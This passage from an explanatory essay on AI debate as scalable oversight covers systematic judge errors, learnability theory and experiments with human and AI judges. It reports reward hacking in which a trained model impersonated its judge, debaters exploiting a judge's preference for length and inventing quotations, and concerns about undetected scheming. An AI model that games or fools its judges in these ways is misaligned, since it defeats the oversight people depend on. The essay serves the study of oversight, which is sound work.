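The added answer key causes little trouble if mistakes are random, because asking more people removes most of them. Shared mistakes are more serious. Suppose the whole panel distrusts small trials and wrongly dismisses the same sound studies. The appeal would then confirm each mistake, and Alice would do best to predict the panel's answer and report it. A dishonest debater could go further and build her case on false sub-claims that she expects the panel to believe. She would win every debate that ended on one of them, so 10,000 debates could be no more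 useful than ten. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes the danger that AI systems will learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases, which researchers call judge hacking.

Zhang and colleagues restrict their model to statements that are definitely true or false, so that they do not have to define truth as the judge's opinion. This suits their running example of a conference timetable, where two sessions either overlap or do not, but it excludes the donor kidney case. There, four working days of debates might be enough to find out what one doctor's principles imply, but not whose principles the hospital should use.

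## Judges who err when there is no answer key

Asking more people removes most of a judge's random errors, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share, however many are asked. UK AISI's safety-case sketch assumes good human input. In online comments, Irving explains that this assumption matters because, if people are systematically biased, the full process of argument that a debate is meant to approximate may itself be unsafe. A debate that reached the same conclusions would then be unsafe too.

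In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025), Hilton and Irving proposed a weaker assumption. The judge may be systematically wrong on some unknown set of questions, but those questions make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how often each comes up under a probability distribution μ. Hilton and Irving wanted assumptions about people that are sensible in advance, can be verified by experiments, and lead to a workable protocol.

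### Overruling the judge

In the protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a set of questions whose total measure under μ is at most ε. Whenever the judge answers one of these questions during the debate, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.

In the earlier example, Alice can establish her claim by showing that most of 99 papers are correct and support it. Suppose the judge assesses each paper, the 99 questions are equally likely, and ε is 10%, so Bob can overrule the judge on nine papers. Only 45 papers meet the standard, but the judge trusts famous universities too much and wrongly accepts nine more. With 54 papers accepted, Alice would win an ordinary debate. Under the new rule, Bob overrules the judge on those nine, which leaves Alice with 45, and she loses.

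Bob may also overrule correct answers. If 66 papers meet the standard, he can reject nine good ones, but Alice still has 57 and wins. If 55 papers meet it, he can cut her total to 46, and she loses although she is right. She needs at least 59 to be safe. Hilton and Irving conclude that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that holds up whichever ε-fraction of the answers is wrong. The limit on sensitivity in the previous example similarly excluded fragile arguments, but it guarded against Alice misreporting the judge's answers, while the overrule guards against the judge's own errors.

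If μ covers a million questions, Bob's set may be too large to write down. Hilton and Irving borrow an idea from cross-examination and take a snapshot of Bob once he has seen the question under debate. They call the snapshot Cliff. Whenever the judge is asked a question during the debate, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether Bob may overrule her, so Bob cannot change his set to suit how the debate is going. The designers can check that Cliff stays within his allowance without using human judgements, by asking him about random questions drawn from μ.

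Cliff must work out beforehand which of the judge's mistakes will matter, and this could be very hard. Hilton and Irving considered building him up gradually as the debate narrows, but they do not know how to divide his allowance when the same question to the judge can come up in different branches of an argument. If the debaters have limited computing power, the rule also covers only sets of mistakes that have an efficient description. A prejudice against small trials would probably qualify, but thousands of unrelated misunderstandings might not.

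### One per cent of which questions?

Suppose a judge could be asked a million different questions, all equally likely, and she answers 99% of them correctly. She is wrong on the other 10,000. Someone with an ordinary question will seldom hit one of these, but debaters trained to win have a reason to look for them and could, in principle, build every argument from them. Hilton and Irving warn that training could steer debates towards strange questions of this kind, in which case a judge's good record on normal questions would not make the debates safe.

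Bob's power to overrule does not remove this difficulty. If designers measure his allowance against all one million questions, he can overrule 10,000 answers, far more than a debate about 99 papers needs. He could refute any false claim, but he could also reject every paper, so Alice would never win even when she was right. A commenter made the same point by replacing the judge with an oracle that knows whether any program eventually stops. If Alice wants to show that one program stops, Bob can overrule the oracle's answers about that program and every other relevant one, because they are a tiny fraction of the total. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

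The designers could instead measure the allowance against the questions that come up in debates, which they can observe once they have trained the debaters. Bob could then no longer reject everything. But the designers would have to assume that the judge is right about 99% of these questions as well. Her record on ordinary questions is weak evidence for that, and it becomes weaker as the debates get stranger.

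### Measuring ε without true answers

The commenter also asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Hilton and Irving want experiments to verify their assumption, but for many questions people would ask a judge, nobody has true answers to compare with hers.

One reply was to put more effort into answering some of the questions, for example by giving them to teams of people with more expertise and more time. This gives designers some idea of ε if they also know μ, which those who proposed this accepted is hard. A few hundred questions can be enough. If a judge agreed with the team on all 299 questions drawn at random from μ, the designers could be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than 1% of questions from μ.

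However, this test measures only disagreement, so it misses errors that the judge and the team share. The judge's error rate can be as high as her rate of disagreement with the team plus the team's own error rate. If the team is wrong on 5% of questions and the judge agrees with it on 99%, she could be wrong on up to 6%, and the designers cannot measure the team's error rate. Extra effort can also reinforce a mistake. *Confirmation Bias* describes an experiment in which people became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing research online, including when the answers were wrong.

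The method works best where a right answer exists and careful people tend to find it. For a proof of several thousand pages, a team of mathematicians could spend a day on each of 299 lines and would miss few mistakes. For the caffeine review, a team could reliably find out whether a trial was randomised, but it would do no better than a single reader at noticing studies that journals had rejected and nobody could find.

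When the criteria are vague, the team has to define them before it can find any errors. It might decide that a good colleague is one who shares credit and meets deadlines, then mark an employer's judgements by that standard. The resulting ε measures how closely the employer follows the team's convention. A large company might want to know this, but it still wouldn't know whether people who meet the standard do the job well.

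For contested values, two equally careful teams can give different answers. Suppose two doctors disagree about who should receive the kidney in 30% of cases. Whichever answer key the hospital adopts, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one doctor is wrong at least 15% of the time. More time and expertise would not bring both rates below 1% unless one of the doctors changed her mind. The hospital could reduce one doctor's error rate ε to zero by declaring her answers correct, but it would learn nothing about her judgement.

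Another reply to the commenter was to choose ε according to what the work can tolerate. Designers would raise it until the system stopped making progress on its task, such as AI safety research, then lower it slightly. This gives them the largest margin for error that still allows progress, but the judge may make more mistakes than the margin covers. If progress stops when ε reaches 2% and the judge is wrong on 5% of questions, a dishonest Alice can still win. The method also requires someone to recognise progress. Mathematicians would notice if no proof ever got through, and an employer would notice if no applicant ever reached an interview, but the employer might not notice if the wrong applicants were being interviewed.

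A related discussion concerned what to do when people's principles are unreliable. One commenter argued that people easily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, so human philosophy could probably not withstand systems trying to influence it. The commenter compared this to running debates in which Newton's theory settles every question about physics. A defender of the research replied that physicists knew the speeds and distances at which they had tested Newton's theory, and had seen signs of its limits long before they had a replacement. Debaters might similarly persuade a judge that her principles can't settle a question, even if they couldn't teach her better ones. The system would be less useful because it could not act on all the information it had, but people might manage with that unless they were competing with someone who had no such limit.

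The overrule can produce this kind of answer. In the kidney case, Bob can defeat the argument for the younger patient by replacing just the judgement that years of life matter more than fairness. If Alice argues for the other patient, he can replace the opposite judgement. Both arguments fail, which correctly shows that the decision depends on one disputed value. Another participant in the discussion thought that ethical questions have no true answer, and that working out how to deliberate about them is a separate problem from making debate work, but the hospital has to solve both problems before it can use the kidney.

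### A judge whom the debaters have to learn

Bob can overrule the judge's mistakes only if he knows where they are. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that theorists usually take this knowledge for granted. Most earlier work analyses whether the right answer wins a game in front of a known judge. But training may fail to find a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner and colleagues argue that debate is a way of training systems, so a theory also has to explain how a system learns the right answers.

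Lechner and colleagues also doubt that an AI system's advantage over people will be mainly computational. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a simple formal computer, or a quantum version of one, can efficiently simulate any computer that anyone could build. Even a very intelligent system is therefore unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. They think AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has probably learned something about the proteins that occur in nature, so its success is not a counterexample. They use these limits to argue that theorists should study learning, whereas a reader of Hubinger's ranking had used similar limits to question whether the proposals could be shown to be safe.

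Their description fits most ordinary questions better than the PSPACE model does. A system that helps an employer decide whether to interview Eve would be useful because it had learned from thousands of earlier applications, not because it could search exponentially many lines of play. Limiting the debaters' computing power, as in doubly-efficient debate, does not answer the criticism, because the debaters still need to predict how people will judge each step.

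Lechner and colleagues model debate as online learning, in which a system improves while it answers a series of questions. Each round goes as follows:

1. A question arrives, and one debater, the Proposer, predicts "yes" or "no".
2. The Proposer argues for this prediction, and the other debater, the Responder, replies. They do this a fixed number of times.
3. The judge gives a verdict based on their arguments.

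The debaters know a list of judges that includes the real one, but not which one she is. For each judge on the list, every question has a right answer, which is the one a perfect Proposer could get her to accept whatever the Responder said. The debaters see only verdicts, not these right answers, and if they argue badly, a verdict can be wrong even though the judge has made no mistake. The theorist, who knows the right answers, counts the Proposer's wrong predictions.

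### Cooperating and opposing debaters

Earlier formal models scored each debater by the number of rounds it lost. Lechner and colleagues show that a theory of learning cannot rely on a debater's worst-case score. A perfect Proposer beats every Responder in every round, so every Responder has the same worst-case score and counts as optimal, even one that never challenges anything. In one of their examples, the Proposer has at least a one in four chance of settling on a wrong answer with a weak argument. If the Responder lets the argument stand, the two debaters repeat the mistake forever.

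The remedy is to count only the Responder's losses in rounds it could have won. These losses are called its regret, and only a Responder that attacks weak arguments can keep its regret at zero. In the same example, the Proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the debates continue. This correction matters more for proofs than for training, because a real system rewarded for each win would already have a reason to attack weak arguments.

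Another example compares opposing debaters with cooperating ones. The judge answers one special question correctly whatever the debaters say. There are also infinitely many ordinary questions, all with the right answer "no". For each ordinary question, the Proposer can choose between two arguments, only one of which the Responder can refute. Which one the Responder can refute varies between questions without any pattern.

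Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they answer "no" to every ordinary question, guess the first time the special question comes up, and afterwards repeat what the judge said.

An opposing Proposer must avoid losing debates as well as answer correctly. It also answers "no" to the ordinary questions, but it cannot tell which argument is safe. If every question is new, it loses half of its debates on average, and no strategy can guarantee fewer losses. A Proposer that never learns the special question and guesses afresh every time also loses at most half of its debates on average, so it meets the best possible guarantee. Yet if the special question comes up in every round, half of its answers are wrong.

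Lechner and colleagues conclude that competition can fail where cooperation succeeds, but their example supports this only in a limited sense. A Proposer that remembered the judge's verdict on the special question would meet the same guarantee and make at most one mistake. Competition itself therefore doesn't prevent learning, but worst-case regret is too weak a standard to rule out a Proposer that ignores feedback.

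They suggest that designers explore training with cooperating systems. Cooperating debaters share the aim of making few mistakes, but nobody in the model can see the mistakes, so designers could not reward the debaters for avoiding them. Irving and colleagues made their debaters compete so that the judge's verdict would be enough to reward honesty. Without competition, designers would need another reason to believe the systems were arguing in good faith.

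### What a misjudged round costs

Lechner and colleagues next allow the judge to be wrong in k rounds. They measure the difficulty of a problem by d, the largest number of mistakes that an unlucky series of questions can force on the best pair of cooperating debaters when the judge is never wrong. (This applies to debaters that don't choose at random.)

In the example behind the main result, the same question comes up repeatedly. With d = 10, the debaters have 40 possible arguments. If the right answer is "no", the judge always says "no". If it is "yes", exactly one of the 40 arguments convinces her, and the debaters don't know which. They can show her two arguments in each round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between predicting "yes" and "no" until they know the answer, they make at most ten mistakes.

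Now suppose the right answer is "yes", but the judge may wrongly reject the winning argument up to five times. The debaters cannot rule out an argument until they have shown it to her six times. They may need 120 rounds to show her all 40 arguments that many times, and they can make 60 mistakes if they alternate their predictions. In general, k misjudged rounds can lead to (k + 1)d mistakes.

Ordinary online learning is much less sensitive to errors. The system makes a prediction and then sees an answer, which may be wrong. For a single repeated question, it can predict whichever answer it has seen more often. If k of the answers it sees are wrong, it makes at most 2k + 1 mistakes.

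| Wrong verdicts or answers (k) | Most mistakes when learning from debates, d = 10 | Most mistakes when shown the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 5 | 60 | 11 |
| 20 | 210 | 41 |

The difference also affects the long-run error rate. In ordinary online learning, good methods make about k mistakes plus an amount that grows more slowly, so if 1% of the answers used for learning are wrong, the error rate approaches 1%. In the debate example, suppose the judge is wrong in 100 of 10,000 rounds. With 40 arguments, the debaters may make 1,010 mistakes, an error rate of about 10%. With 200 arguments, ruling out every argument would take 10,100 rounds, so the debaters could still be guessing at the end and be wrong half the time.

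These figures assume that the judge's mistakes occur where they do the most damage. A judge who erred at random in 1% of rounds would reject the winning argument six times in a row only once in a trillion attempts. The judge in the example is more like an employer who dislikes career breaks and rejects the best argument for Eve every time. A designer who measures only the average error rate cannot tell these two judges apart, so it is worth finding out which arguments people misjudge.

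In another of the paper's examples, mistakes at random times are enough to prevent learning. Even when the judge is working properly, she gives the wrong verdict after one in four possible exchanges of arguments, because the debaters have argued badly. Debaters who choose their arguments at random can allow for this by following the majority of her verdicts, and they make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average. But if she also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, whatever they argue, she is right in only three-quarters of the other two-thirds, which is half of all rounds. Her verdicts are then no more informative than a coin toss. A system that saw the answers directly, with a third of them wrong, would still learn the right one from the majority.

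The general result is that for every d there is a problem in which k misjudged rounds force any pair of debaters to make on the order of dk mistakes. Like the theorems about PSPACE and NEXP, this is an asymptotic bound that leaves out a constant factor. Some problems are this sensitive, but debates about job applications may not be. Calculating d for an employer would require a list of all the ways she might judge an argument.

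Lechner and colleagues also prove that one randomised method makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any problem. It runs 4k copies of the best learner and follows the majority, but lets only one copy, chosen at random, learn from each verdict. Here the constant is known, but it is too large for the bound to help with small problems. With d = 10 and k = 100, the bound is 16,000 mistakes, which is useless for a run of 10,000 debates.

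### Evidence that fails together

Shared mistakes can also arise when people combine their judgements. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, one of them Irving, study this problem in AI alignment research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research needed to make the next system safe. This research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the systems doing the research tried to sabotage it.

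Bowkis and colleagues contrast fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on the right answers. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, most can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could define exactly what counts as one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of them is "systematically flawed".

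One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a safe, weak system reveals about a powerful one. Researchers cannot test this by putting the powerful system where it could do serious harm. In other sciences, later experiments can supply a missing answer. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and they abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But a wrong safety assessment might be discovered only after people had relied on it to deploy a dangerous system.

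Training on human approval makes an AI system's errors harder to catch because it removes the ones reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Trained debaters could likewise learn to exploit the questions a judge gets wrong. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a system that is preparing a test for scheming and names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

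Even when every piece of research is sound, people can combine the results wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the odds that the system is not scheming start out even, and each paper doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a one in five chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the ten papers are no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 10%, a hundred times higher.

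Bowkis and colleagues identify several reasons why research results might fail together. AI systems with the same training data and parameters tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases, and whole research fields share methods and assumptions. Some of these links are easy to find, such as a technique used in two papers. Others don't show up when we compare papers two at a time. Similarly, if we toss two fair coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. The links can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

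Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate can deal with this. They expect some of the points that reach the judge to remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, although debate is still useful if each point is easier to judge than the original question. Their more serious concern is how the answers are combined. In the 2018 version of debate, the smaller claims combine by deduction, so if they are all true, the conclusion is true too. A safety assessment combines probabilities, and the right way to combine them depends on how the uncertainties are related. In the example of the ten papers, Bob could check every paper and find nothing wrong.

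This criticism is strongest against the early protocols. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's estimates take earlier results into account, so if he realises that ten papers rest on one theory, he can say that once the first has failed, the others probably will too. In an ordinary debate, he could tell the judge about the theory, and she would easily understand why it matters. Both approaches require Bob to know that the papers share a theory.

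As a precaution, the designers have two copies of one model debate each other, so that both know the same things. Irving warns that if Bob were very different from Alice, she could use arguments that he has no way to answer. But copies also have the same training and probably the same blind spots, so Bob may not notice an assumption that Alice has never questioned. A different model might notice it, but would be less able to follow her arguments.

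Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to make the evidence easier to combine. One is to have an AI system select a few key papers, though people would then have to trust its selection. Another is to have it produce a small number of new studies that capture the findings of a large body of work. A separate system would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and the designers would use its success as a score to improve. People would have less to read and fewer connections to trace. However, this would not correct an assumption shared by all the original papers, because new studies that repeated the assumption would predict the papers' conclusions well.

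Most of the proposed experiments need a fuzzy task with known answers, such as a task that experts can judge and other people can't, or a research project that finished after the AI system's training data ended. These experiments would show whether a method of oversight helps people weigh connected evidence when someone has access to the truth. They are less suitable for studying disagreements about values. An expert can tell a layperson which of ten papers share a flawed method, but one doctor has no comparable authority to tell another how much weight to give fairness.

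## Experiments on questions with known answers

Most experiments on debate use questions with an answer key that the judge cannot see. None of them tests a theorem directly, because the experimenters did not measure how costs grow with the size of a problem. But anyone who took the theorems as a guide would expect four things:

1. A judge who hears a debate does better than one who answers alone.
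2. Two competing systems help more than a single adviser.
3. Further rounds help, since each statement adds a quantifier.
4. Stronger debaters lead to better verdicts, since the theorems assume optimal play.

### Hidden pixels and hidden stories

Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper includes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, whose labels gave the right answers. The judge was a program that guessed the digit from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six chosen by the debaters, even though half of those came from the debater arguing for the wrong digit. This fits the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But this judge lacked information, whereas the judge in the PSPACE theorem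 can read the whole question and lacks computing power.

In 2024 Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave debaters a similar advantage with text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two AI systems read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the parts of the story they quoted, and the answer key came from a reading-comprehension test. Unaided, AI judges were right 48% of the time and people 60%. Debate raised these figures to 76% and 88%. Judges also did better when the researchers had optimised the debaters to be persuasive. We would expect this from the assumption of optimal play, but persuasive training might instead have helped liars more. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage in such experiments weakens when the judge can read the passage, so some of the gain probably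 comes from finding evidence rather than checking it better.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, extended the tests the same year to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time. They also did better with debate than on their own when the text was hidden from them, but the results were mixed on other tasks. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

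Debate was less reliable in mathematics and coding than on tasks with hidden text. This fits poorly with the complexity analogy, because mathematics and coding come closest to the theorem's setting, in which everyone can read the question but some can compute more. A defender could fairly reply that nobody had trained these models to debate, so they were far from optimal play, but then the theorem makes no prediction about such models.

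### When does a critic help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) examines this kind of gap more closely. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem and an argument for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, writes a response agreeing or disagreeing, with reasons. A weaker judge, which can read the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems, with test cases as the answer key, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, whose solutions must match a hidden grid exactly.

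The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. This is a fairer baseline than a consultant who must defend an assigned answer. The judge's score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
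|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The two small differences could be due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, and they consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate.

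The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain these results, since it is wider for the second pair (13 points) than for the first (8.5), but only the first pair benefited. In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge also relied too much on the critic. gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it reached with one.

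This failure cannot occur in the theorem's setting, where the judge always performs the final check and Bob always finds the flaw. The gains support the idea that an opponent can help, but a designer could not have used the analogy to predict which three pairs would benefit.

The experiment also counts against the expectation that further rounds help. In the three successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements agreed with those who read the rebuttals on 94–99% of verdicts. A solution and a critique already have the ∃∀ form, and the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Perhaps one short objection was enough to expose most mistakes in these problems. If so, the theorem would still hold for harder problems, but the extra quantifiers would be irrelevant to this designer.

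The researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs. They measured the quality of verdicts but did not train any system on them. The verdicts could be useful for training, because debate mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points in the successful pairs.

### Training against a weak judge

Training is a harder test, because a system rewarded for fooling the judge will learn to do so. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with rewards from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Except in one comparison, they used the right answers only to measure progress.

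When the model presented solutions to the judge without debate, its rewards rose while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that gained whatever reward the solver lost, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly.

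The two-point improvement is small, but the stability may matter more. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy stays at its peak is safer than one where the developer has to stop training at the right moment. Training also restored accuracy when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, although an instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment.

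An extra round, in which Alice could answer Bob's critique, made no difference with the ordinary judge. It helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge was most reliable with the extra round and least reliable when it heard only Alice. A designer might expect this pattern from the theorem, in which the debaters do work that the judge cannot.

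But the debates differed from those in the theorem. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and she replied in capital letters. In early trials without a word limit, Bob won on almost every problem by writing very long critiques, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words, which stopped this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

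The theorem was correct about the direction of the effect, since competition did protect the judge. It did not show that length would matter, because a critique's length has no effect on H. The designers had to find the word limit by trial and error.

There is also some evidence that a weak judge may not need competition. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two advisers settle their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with collaboration, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. We would expect the reverse if opposition mattered most to the weakest judges. The result comes from one pair of advisers, and an adviser trained to deceive might not collaborate in good faith.

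### People as judges

Debate is meant to help people, who already have their own beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged whether claims were true, such as one comparing cloth and surgical masks, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. Experts had labelled the claims by checking them against journal articles. The AI systems had reference sources to cite, so they had an advantage over the participants in information as well as general knowledge.

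Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right one kept it only 39.5% of the time. For sceptical judges, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also measured the judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the result (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. If we read their ratings as probabilities, the judges would have scored better after consultancy by always saying 50%.

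People disagree publicly about these claims, but the claims still have right answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) also uses claims with right answers, about ten unfamiliar technologies, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The researchers wrote one true and one false statement for each of 100 subtopics, but no specialist checked this answer key. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements in front of non-experts, so the gap between debaters and judges was in knowledge and skill.

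| Format, human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The first and last improvements are statistically significant, but the judges in the debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing. We can infer from the percentages that this group had 92 members, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67% for their final accuracy, so they may have finished no better than chance. When another group read a debate and then answered a related question, 58.4% were right, and the confidence interval for that result also includes 50%. The experiment is better evidence that debate can correct a false belief than that it makes people reliable.

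Groups of AI judges did not show the same gain from voting. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. The complexity analogy gives no basis for predicting these results, because the theorems assume a single judge with no prior beliefs.

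### Trusting the adviser as a rival method

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because its choice of side contains no information. A real assistant is usually right, so people can do well by believing it. *Confirmation Bias* (AAAI 2026) examines how much of debate's earlier successes can be explained by this easy baseline.

The researchers reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. On factual questions from a test called MMLU, conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.52 turns, compared with 5.60 for those that led to a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people did not consult the model. The researchers suggest that many participants answered when they already knew and otherwise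 deferred to the model.

This strategy can make the pair more accurate than either partner alone, even if the person has no skill at supervision. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses on the rest, so she is right 55% of the time. A model is right 70% of the time, both overall and on the questions she doesn't know. If she defers to the model whenever she doesn't know the answer, the pair will be right 82% of the time, although she never detects a mistake in the model's reasoning. She would no longer improve the pair's accuracy if the model learned everything she knows.

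The researchers claim only that deference may explain part of the gain, and their evidence is indirect. Longer conversations may go with more mistakes because harder questions lead to both. The researchers also found no link between conversation length and mistakes on questions about long stories, where few participants could have known the answer already.

Their two new experiments tested whether simple help could make people more accurate than they would be if they just accepted the model's answers. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Others who also read a short argument for each answer, in effect a one-turn debate, were right 73% of the time. Debate gave them no detectable advantage over accepting the model's answers.

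In the main experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions, with expert-verified answers, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts reviewed the cases where GPT-4's answer was wrong and thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to help. Some participants took a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation, and one wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

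The main experiment has no opponent, so it provides no evidence about the debate theorems, but it raises the question of which baseline is fair. Developers who want to know whether debate improves on everyday use should compare it with trusting the model. If they fear that a system will lie about the questions that matter most, its usual 75% accuracy offers little reassurance, and a consultant who is often wrong is the better comparison.

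### An experiment with no answer key

At least one experiment has used questions without right answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) started with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four AI models each question several times, in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another in front of a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

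Carro and colleagues could not measure accuracy, so they counted wins and calculated Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate skill from results. All four models had higher ratings when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means arguing for what one does not believe.

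Another possible explanation is that the judge already shared the debaters' opinions, in which case a debater would win more often with its own view even if honesty gave it no advantage. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of the repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing and whichever side each defended, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its own beliefs played a large part. The debaters also often agreed with one another. For example, when keeping a promise meant breaking the law, they consistently put the law first.

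A second measure gave the opposite result. When GPT-5-chat compared single arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The researchers had no answer key, so they could not check which measure tracked the truth or choose between the two definitions of success.

The theorem predicts neither result, because these questions had no right answers.

### From known answers to unknown ones

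The DeepMind researchers say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate transfer to tasks without verifiable answers. More results on mathematics can't settle this. A good argument for transfer would have to show that the judge succeeds on verifiable tasks for a reason that also applies to those without verifiable answers.

In the coding experiment, a useful critic might name an input that made the program fail, and the judge could work through it. An objection to a proof of several thousand pages can also point to a specific error that the judge can check, so success with short proofs is some evidence about long ones, provided the critic can still find the error. But when a critic objects to Eve's career break, the employer has to decide how much it matters, and the coding problems never required that kind of decision.

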